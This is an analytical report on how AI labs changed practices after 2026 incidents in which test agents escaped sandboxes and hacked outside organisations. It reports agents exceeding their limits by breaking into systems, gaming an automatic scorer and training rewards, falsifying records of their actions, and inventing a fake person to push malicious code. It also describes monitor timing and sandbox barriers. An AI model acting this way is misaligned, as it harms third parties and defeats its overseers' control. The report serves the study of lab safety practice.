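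An observer can sometimes tell forgetting from a change of priorities by asking staff why a rule exists. If everyone knows the reason but managers drop the rule anyway, the company hasn't forgotten the lesson.

### When safety staff leave a lab

A fast-growing lab can lose much of its memory even if few people leave. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees worked on the response to an incident, and 2% of them leave each month. After two years about 62 remain. If the lab has meanwhile doubled in size, they make up 3% of its staff, down from 10%. Most meetings about risk will then include no one who worked on the response.

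Some employees are also more likely to leave than others. Barkett and colleagues mention safety researchers who left labs saying that products had come first. Lo describes how employees who fit a company's culture do better there, while the rest feel pressure to adapt or leave, which strengthens the culture. If the most worried staff are the most likely to resign, a lab will lose caution faster than its overall turnover suggests.

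A researcher may resign over safety because managers understand the danger and have decided to accept it, so a resignation does not necessarily mean that the lab has forgotten anything. But it can cause forgetting later, because the next managers will have one fewer person to warn them. The knowledge may also survive elsewhere, since a safety researcher who moves to a rival lab can take their caution with them, as the bank executives who had worked at distressed banks did when they changed employers.

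Berger and Udell suggest that banks could slow the loss by giving junior loan officers early practice with troubled loans, and by assigning experienced officers to loans that have gone well for a long time, where they might notice subtle signs of trouble. A lab could likewise put new engineers on incident response in their first year, and ask people who were there in July 2026 to review the test environments that have had no problems since.

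### What management can switch off

Rules, tools and records can all outlast the people who created them, but most of them remain under the control of managers who may one day want to move faster:

| Where the lesson is | What can erase it | Can it outlast a change of staff? | Can management switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Resignations, promotions, lack of practice | No | Partly, by moving them to other work |
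| Written rules | Exceptions, looser interpretation, revision | Yes, though staff may forget the reasons | Yes, by rewriting them |
| Teams with authority | Loss of staff, budget or the power to stop work | Yes, if the company refills the posts | Yes, by reorganising |
| Tools and automatic checks | Cost-cutting, ignored alerts, new model behaviour | Yes, while someone maintains them | Yes, perhaps without outsiders noticing |
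| Internal records | Deletion, neglect | Yes | Yes |
| Published records | Neglect | Yes | No, once others have copies |

The published account is therefore the most durable thing OpenAI has kept from the July break-in, but it won't stop a training run. The monitoring might stop one, but a manager could weaken it with a small change to a settings file. A lab that wanted its caution to survive a change of management could publicly announce what its monitoring covers and promise to disclose any reduction. Managers could still cut the monitoring, but they would have to explain why or break a public promise.

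## What AI labs changed after their own incidents

A lab that has had an incident usually announces a list of changes, and almost anything on such a list sounds cautious. Three tests help to show which changes matter:

- *Cost:* did the lab give up time, money or a release?
- *Reach:* did the change deal only with the fault behind the incident, or also with faults that nobody had found yet?
- *Duration:* did the lab keep the change after it became inconvenient?

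If a bus's brakes fail, the company can replace that bus's brake pads, which is cheap and fixes one fault. It can take the whole fleet off the road for a week of inspections, which loses a week's fares but may reveal other faults. Or it can inspect every bus every month, and still be doing so five years later, when the managers who remember the accident have retired.

A change can pass all three tests and still be useless, because a lab can spend heavily for years on a safeguard that doesn't work. The tests also don't show why the lab made the change.

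### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI began making changes before it fully understood the break-in. It quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the research model behind most of the activity. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI says it fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

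In early July, staff fixed the service that the agents had broken into and restarted the tests. This time they went much further and also stopped work that had no known connection with the break-in. That disrupted training, because a model learning to work as an agent needs to run code.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning applied only to the latest models it meant to release, and the company continued smaller-scale training and tests. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Anthropic's chief executive later described a delay three times as long as very substantial.

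The hold on the largest planned run could have set OpenAI back more, because it had no end date. OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs first to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, but it did not say in either of its August posts how much evidence would be enough. If managers had started the run because they were tired of waiting, outsiders would have had no standard to hold them to.

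OpenAI's new isolation rules cover more than the fault that let the agents out. The agents escaped their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) by breaking into a single service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages to the sandboxes and had its own connection to the internet. The new rules are meant to ensure that no single compromised job or service opens a way out, and OpenAI has removed some services that many jobs shared.

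A second barrier helps a great deal, but some runs can still escape when a lab tests on a large scale. Suppose one run in a hundred gets past any one barrier. With two independent barriers, one run in 10,000 gets past both. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. At that invented rate, about 14 of them would have escaped. The number could be higher in practice, because two barriers may share a weakness and agents may tell each other how to get through, as OpenAI's did.

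A lab also needs to notice when a model gets out. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored its employees' coding agents and large reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor the tests in which the break-in began. Its new system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

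OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes under the new rule to rule out a false alarm, so a model could continue for about an hour after the initial detection.

Monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20%, so OpenAI needs about 200 more chips to check the output of every 1,000 chips running monitored models. The overhead is a smaller share of the company's total computing, because the rule doesn't cover work such as pre-training.

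Isolation and monitoring limit what a misbehaving model can do, but OpenAI also tried to make misbehaviour less likely. It found that models had increasingly probed hidden files and network settings during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

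Training models to stop when a task is impossible has the broadest reach of the August changes, because a model that stops won't look for undiscovered security flaws. But the training may teach models to behave well only in situations like those in July.

### The second pause

In September a research model got onto the internet again. It used a configuration error to gain limited access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) traces the escape to a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It dates the restart of training to 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

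The escape showed that the August measures were insufficient. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, says that OpenAI had closed some of its training environment's outside connections after July but kept others for collecting performance figures, keeping logs and checking identities. The company also used a lot of computing power to run AI agents that attacked the environment to find its weaknesses. They found flaws in nearly all of the remaining services that gave them limited internet access.

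So in August OpenAI still assumed that it could train a frontier model with a live internet connection if it guarded the connection well enough. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by October the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, but barred internet access during frontier training.

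OpenAI also reacted differently to the two escapes. On 27 June, staff knew that agents had crossed a boundary and let the test continue. The September escape reportedly resulted in limited internet access and a connection to an outside chatbot, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. This is the best evidence that the July break-in changed how OpenAI responds to warnings. However, only two months had passed since the break-in, and several state governments were questioning the company, which gave it good reason to stop at any sign of trouble.

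Offline training creates ongoing work for engineers, who have to copy any outside software or information the models need into the sealed environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". The agents had been able to reach Artifactory because some tasks required them to install software. Some tasks still do, so staff will have a recurring reason to ask for a connection.

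The ban on internet access also has no end date. OpenAI intends to keep it until the company itself considers its other safeguards good enough. If OpenAI restores access in 2027, outsiders will need to know what those safeguards are to tell whether the company has solved the problem or become less careful.

### Whether the held run resumed

OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Reports of the October restart concern the company's most advanced models in general and don't establish whether they include this run. It could have started between the two pauses, started on or after 1 October, or still be on hold. This delay may have been much more expensive than the 11-day pause, but whether or when it ended isn't public.

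During the September pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for continuing such runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power.

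A rule like this would apply to every frontier run, whether or not anything had gone wrong. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules. Training restarted three days later.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a finished model is costly. The tests concerned the model's behaviour, not the network fault that had let agents out in July. The later release could mean that OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted more risk. Comparing the two models' results on the same tests would help show which.

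In November, OpenAI set out its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Once staff order a halt, research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds.

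In August, OpenAI named automatic shutdown for severe problems as a long-term goal, and within three months it had carried out part of that plan. With the automatic stop, staff no longer have to make the decision they got wrong in June. The 35 seconds matter less, because in June and July staff spent the time noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

On 2 November, OpenAI also announced that it was preparing another internal "security sprint" with an outside firm, Cathedral, which would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. All of this suggests that the response outlasted the first weeks of publicity. But by early December 2026, all of the changes had been in force for less than five months, far too short a time to show that they would last.

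### Anthropic

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company had also argued, Axios reported, that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety guardrails.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of past ones. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in runs dating back to April. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment, which was left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. The models' instructions told them that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation.

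At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused, for several weeks, the training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and settings in which models practise). Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for staff review or better monitoring.

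Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and OpenAI's lasted two, but Anthropic's covered only part of its reinforcement learning. If the higher-risk environments made up a tenth of that work, stopping them for six weeks would lose as much training as stopping all of it for about four days. Anthropic hasn't published the share, so we can't tell which company gave up more.

The pause went beyond the outside tests where the break-ins had happened, since Anthropic also stopped part of its own training. During the pause, the company built a detector for attempts to probe or escape the environment. The version for tests blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works, it acts much sooner than a rule that gives staff half an hour to decide.

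Anthropic also made simpler changes. It asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and to tell the model what it may and may not do. It recommends giving the model an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. If that statement is false, the model may treat any real website it finds as part of the exercise, as Anthropic's models did.

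The company's explanation of the break-ins changed during August, much as OpenAI's had. On 30 July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By 31 August it was also blaming two faults in the models: motivated reasoning that led them to believe real systems were simulated, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Another incident may have contributed to the change. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so the incident could not be attributed to a connection left open by mistake.

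The pause doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's earlier position, which concerned how capable its models were, not whether its test environments were secure. But Anthropic still found reason to stop while following its safety guardrails, which had not covered everything that could go wrong.

### The move of 150 engineers

The best-known change at Anthropic, the move of about 150 product engineers from their usual work, was not a response to its incidents. Axios described the move alongside the summer's pauses, but Anthropic says it began in early April, more than three months before the company knew about any of the break-ins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also gives April. By early summer, most of the teams had met the targets that allowed them to return to their usual work.

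Anthropic says it acted in April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers, and its staff were using far more AI agents than its access controls could handle. Some researchers moved to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. No known break-in had prompted these changes.

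Anthropic had also delayed its own training work twice earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after noticing the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as tasks a model could pass by cheating, and put them back into use only after fixing them.

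All of these count as restraint without a public incident, but they did not cover the area where the next failures happened. Anthropic acknowledges that its work on monitoring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. An incident can therefore help even an already cautious lab by showing what it has overlooked.

Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

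To test whether flawed training could cause break-ins like the summer's, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports spending money on better training environments, though it can't show how much cheating in training contributed to the actual break-ins.

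### Meta

Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. A model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic's three break-ins had a similar cause.

Disclosure exposes a lab to questions from politicians and reporters, but it doesn't make the next test safer. If Meta only had its tester correct the settings, it fixed one fault. If it also began checking every outside test environment before use, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do, the change applied to later tests too.

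### Earlier incidents at OpenAI and xAI

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, within days of releasing it. The update had made the chatbot so agreeable that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update because its measurements and user trials looked good.

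Restoring the previous version was easy. OpenAI also made a broader promise to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the other measurements were good. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with that promise, but it doesn't prove that the lesson of 2025 had lasted, because the July break-in had by then given OpenAI a much stronger reason to take alignment tests seriously.

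The record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to fit the business model hypothesis better. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and promised closer review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler after another change to its instructions. Around the turn of the year, users used it to produce sexualised images of real people, and xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries intervened.

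Each incident had a somewhat different immediate cause, so xAI may have learned to prevent each fault from recurring. But it also promoted Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals. As long as that is part of Grok's appeal, xAI could fix each fault and still be likely to have another incident. This is only a possible reading, because outsiders don't know how many incidents the company's new checks prevented.

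### What else could explain the 2026 pauses

The main alternative explanation for OpenAI's August measures is its finding, announced on 7 August, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra was not involved in the break-in, according to OpenAI's (2026) statement on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

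OpenAI had also written the relevant rule long before, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rule had already had some effect without a known break-in. OpenAI tightened controls in June 2026 as its models approached the highest risk level for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

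So OpenAI would probably have slowed work on Astra even without the Hugging Face break-in. But the finding doesn't easily explain the new monitoring rule, which covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is comparable in scale to the research model behind the break-in, and OpenAI added a further requirement for Astra.

The two causes may also be connected, because "cannot rule out" is a judgement, and evaluators who had just seen a model break into another company may have been more willing to make it.

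OpenAI's statements differ on how far the breach prompted its measures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI denied the measures were simply a reaction to the breach. Eight days later, OpenAI listed the delay to its frontier reinforcement learning runs as part of its response to the incident. Both statements can be true if each event would have justified some delay and the two together made it longer.

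Pressure from staff and the public was building at the same time. More than 1,100 employees of four AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. By 24 July, AI executives were demanding details of the break-in (Fortune, 2026). In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

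The incidents caused much of this pressure, so it is not a rival explanation in the way that the Astra finding is. But the changes may not last, because caution that depends on the attention of employees and prosecutors may fade when their attention does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

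Government action began with the suspension of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, before any of the break-ins became public. The labs therefore already knew that a government could interrupt their business, and in August members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A lab might pause voluntarily to try to avoid a stricter order. The companies have published nothing that shows how much this influenced them.

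The timing and content of each change make some causes more likely than others:

| Change | When | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves engineers to security and freezes changes to its training environments | April | Risks it had identified itself, before it knew of any break-in |
| OpenAI stops research jobs that run code or might reach the internet | Immediately after it discovered the break-in | The break-in |
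| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | After its July review | Its own incidents, and OpenAI's |
| OpenAI requires more monitoring of Astra than of other models | 7 August | The Astra finding |
| OpenAI monitors tool use in training and tests for Sol-level models and above | By 18 August | Mainly the break-in |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run | By 18 August | The break-in and the Astra finding together, perhaps with outside pressure |
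| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, then resumes without internet access | September and October | The September escape |

A change is easiest to credit to an incident when it closely matches what went wrong, as when a lab starts monitoring tests that had gone unmonitored. The hold on OpenAI's largest run is much harder to credit to the break-in, although it may have been the company's most expensive act of caution. OpenAI could make the cause of the hold clearer by publishing the run's start date and the evidence that persuaded managers to allow it. The Preparedness Framework probably deserves most of the credit if that evidence mostly concerned Astra's hacking ability, whereas the break-in probably does if it mostly concerned the cheating and unauthorised communication seen in July.

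## What AI labs learn from each other's incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic had received no complaints and had no sign yet that anything was wrong. If labs usually react like this, one company's incident could make many others more careful.

A lab has less to learn from another company's incident than from its own, because it knows only what the other company publishes, and that may be wrong. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, it said its models had gone there for the answers to the test. Five weeks later, outside researchers found that the agents could already work out the answers, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic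 scorer worked so that they could fool it. A lab that acted on the first account might have protected its answer keys but left its scorer exposed.

OpenAI's staff had to stop research jobs and rebuild systems, while a rival's staff only had to read about the incident. A manager who doesn't want to change anything can also nearly always find some difference between their own lab and the one that had the incident.

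But distance from a failure can also help people learn from it. KC, Staats and Gino (2012) studied heart surgery and found that surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from others' failures than from others' successes. They drew on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain outcomes. Someone who blames their own failure on bad luck may see a colleague's as a mistake. Rival labs might judge OpenAI's monitoring more harshly than OpenAI did, but only if they know as much about it as a surgeon can know about a colleague's operation.

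### Banks that learned from their neighbours

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, tested whether American commercial banks became more likely to survive after other institutions got into trouble. They separated failures from near-failures, local cases from distant ones, and banks from thrifts (savings institutions that mainly make home loans).

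Local failures and near-failures improved a bank's chances of survival more than distant ones did, whether the troubled institution was a bank or a thrift. Near-failures of other banks helped more than outright failures, while for thrifts the two helped equally. One possible reason near-failures of banks helped more is that neighbouring banks could also learn from them how to recover.

Kim and Miner measured survival rather than caution, so their result may not conflict with Bouwman and Malmendier's finding that banks which saw many others fail later took more risk. A bank could learn from its neighbours how to handle a crisis and then feel able to take more risk.

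If the result carries over to AI, labs should learn a lot from each other, because they build similar models, run similar tests and sometimes use the same contractors. Near-misses would be especially valuable to share, but outsiders usually don't hear about a lab's near-miss, whereas they can see a bank's near-failure in its public accounts.

Firms can also learn the wrong lesson from watching each other. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* explains that survivorship bias can make risky practices look profitable even when they aren't. Suppose 100 careful firms each earn 5. Of 100 reckless firms, half earn 10 and half earn nothing and close. Both groups earn 5 on average, but the surviving reckless firms earn twice as much as the careful ones. Labs face a similar problem if they see a rival release models quickly but never hear about its incidents.

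### The 44 cases before July

Labs had some warning before the summer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*, with cases in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, took 24 from public documents, and received two anonymously from companies in the study. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more cases in enough detail for METR to use, so these counts don't show how often each company's models misbehaved.

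In 25 of the 44 cases, an agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case, if the companies had applied it. METR also warned that it couldn't rule out much more serious incidents that companies had missed or not reported.

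OpenAI was not monitoring the tests in which the July break-in began, and Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts afterwards. By the end of May, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already entered outside systems without permission, but none of these incidents was public.

It is hard to establish what the four companies did with METR's findings before July. METR gave each company a private report, which may have led to unannounced changes. Neither Anthropic's long August account of its safety work nor OpenAI's July disclosure mentions the METR report. Anthropic's account attributes that year's earlier work to problems the company had noticed itself, and the freeze on its training environments began in April, before METR published.

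The companies had only about two months to act, and METR had studied agents' behaviour in general, not the security of hacking tests. Even so, no lab publicly searched its records in response to 44 documented cases, while a single break-in with a named victim led Anthropic to start a search within two days. US airlines similarly became safer after near-misses only when the danger was obvious.

### Who disclosed what, and why

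Willison, a software developer, has kept a running record of these incidents that covers the disclosures through the autumn (Willison, 2026). Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic's models had used, also ran tests for other labs.

| Made public in 2026 | What had happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it |
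| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI traced the activity and announced it |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| 4 August | Agents took unsanctioned action online in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute reported it |
| By 5 August | An OpenAI model exploited a real website during an Irregular test | OpenAI published an account |
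| 5 August | A Meta model hacked a company during an Irregular test | The press reported it and Meta confirmed it |
| 4 September | OpenAI agents left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki | Outside researchers found them |
| Mid-September | OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software library service, in May | Three of the same researchers found it |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May during an Irregular test | The Wall Street Journal asked and Google confirmed it |
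| By 7 October | OpenAI agents had edited Wikimedia sites and tried to exploit a note-taking tool | The Wikimedia Foundation searched its own records |
| 9 October | Anthropic agents had used outside websites' forms, including one for US visas | Anthropic described it without naming the sites, which the New York Times then reported |

Anthropic wrote that it began its July review "in response to this incident". Staff had found all three break-ins by the day after they started looking, although evidence of the earliest had been in the company's files for about three months. The two victims the company managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

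A smaller search could easily have missed the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. If Anthropic had checked a random tenth of the runs, the chance of missing all six would have been 0.9⁶, or about 53%. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to check every run.

The evidence for the other labs is weaker. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported the incident from unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) then reported Meta's confirmation. Meta blamed an error by Irregular, which explains how the model got out but not what led Meta to discover it.

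Google knew about its incidents in July, according to the Wall Street Journal's report, which Willison quotes. That timing fits either a search after OpenAI's disclosure or a warning from Irregular, which was also investigating after Anthropic alerted it on 27 July. Google said it hadn't thought the hacks warranted disclosure, because they caused the companies no harm and Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real.

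So one lab clearly searched because of another's disclosure, and two more may have done so. Labs were less willing to disclose than to search. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not told the public about the wiki, although it had urged others to learn from the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders also had to uncover the RubyGems attack and prompt Google's confirmation.

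Google's decision also kept useful information from rival labs. Gemini had found some passwords in a public repository and guessed others. A lab that knew this in July could have checked whether its own models tried the same things. It could also have studied why Gemini stopped, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had continued even after recognising that a target was real.

### How different is "different"?

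Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its account, but called its own incidents "quite different" because it had found them itself, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and its newest model had stopped when it identified a target as real. Anthropic also considered the causes mainly operational, but had changed that view by the end of August.

Despite these differences, Anthropic learned from OpenAI's incident. Anthropic's own incidents had not required a sandbox escape, so they alone gave it little reason to strengthen its sandboxes. OpenAI's incident gave it a stronger one. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and set unreleased models to look for ways out. It also used details OpenAI had published to build the simulations in which it tested the model it had deliberately trained badly. This is the clearest evidence in the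 2026 record that a lab changed something because of a rival's incident and not just its own.

Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that the right response was to "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". That was one employee's view, but it is a useful rule because it stops a lab from using every difference in circumstances as an excuse to dismiss the incident.

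How much a lab should learn from a rival's incident depends on how likely it is that both have the same weakness. Suppose a lab puts the chance of an industry-wide weakness in testing at 20%. If the weakness exists, each lab has a 50% chance of a break-in during the year, and otherwise only 10%. After one rival's break-in, the chance that the weakness is industry-wide becomes

*(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%*

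After a second, it is about 86%. By then, a lab that still thinks it is different needs a good reason.

This calculation assumes that the two incidents are independent. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 were not, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached real companies during tests that Irregular ran, so those incidents are partly evidence about one contractor. The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence of a wider problem because it began in OpenAI's own test environment.

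Even an organisation that specialises in AI risk can fail to change a test after a warning, as the UK AI Security Institute's case shows. In tests from 25 to 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access with the developers' cybersecurity filters off. In 19 of 122 attempts, an agent took action on the live internet that the institute hadn't approved. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainers of a real software project to accept malicious code, and invented a second person to vouch for it.

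An open connection makes it more important to control what agents do with it, though the institute might have reasoned that its test was different because agents could not escape from an environment that was already open.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Platformer later reported nearly 1,400. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

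In the text Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules for controlling how fast AI is used to build better AI. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

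The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, and its organisers may well have started work on it before 21 July, so it is weak evidence that labs had learned from OpenAI's incident. It also committed nobody to restraint, because it called for a way to slow down later but set no condition under which a company would have to use it.

In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. Anthropic had already said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable arrangement as soon as possible. Such a framework could slow a lab's rivals as well, which a single lab's reaction to an incident can't do.

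### Who has to report what

A lab can learn from another lab's incident only if it hears about it, and in most cases in 2026 the company involved decided whether to disclose it. After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment found in training, testing and use, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, replied that voluntary disclosure had limits and that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events.

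Companies have reasons not to disclose their AI incidents. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Its founder, McGregor, began work on it in 2018 because companies were repeating each other's mistakes. He hoped that they would eventually contribute their own cases, but eight years later few do (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

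McGregor mainly blames legal liability, because a lawyer suing the company could use an honest account of what went wrong. He suggests that a company's lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. He also suggests that governments start by collecting reports of security incidents, where they have experience and face less opposition. The first suggestion could make each company safer, but rivals wouldn't necessarily learn anything from it.

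Disclosure also attracts political scrutiny. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, and two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote a letter about the security failures. Such scrutiny is legitimate, but it gives the next company a reason to delay disclosure in case nobody finds out.

California and the European Union require some reports. OpenAI (2026) had published a framework in May explaining how its practices, including its response to incidents, fitted both sets of rules:

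| Channel | Who reports | To whom | Do near-misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Any lab that chooses to | The public | If the lab wants them to |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The public | Yes, if someone knows about them |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Rarely |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | The EU's AI Office | Only as background to a serious incident |

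SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the events it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such deception counts even if it causes no harm, unless it occurs in a test designed to produce it. A lawyer could argue that this provision covers the July agents, which tried to falsify records of what they had done, but Johnston reads the law as not covering these events.

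The EU code sets shorter reporting deadlines for the worst events, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The break-in at Hugging Face resembles such a breach, but it is less clear how the reporting duty applies to a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Meta declined to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

Both systems send reports to officials, so neither is mainly a way for labs to learn from each other. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Google might learn from a summary that an unnamed lab's model had escaped a test, but not how it escaped.

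A proposed federal law would not have required July's incident to be reported either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, named the break-in as an example of the danger. But the Act's reporting duty covers only severe events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in happened during a structured test. The draft was dated 13 July, before anybody knew about OpenAI's role.

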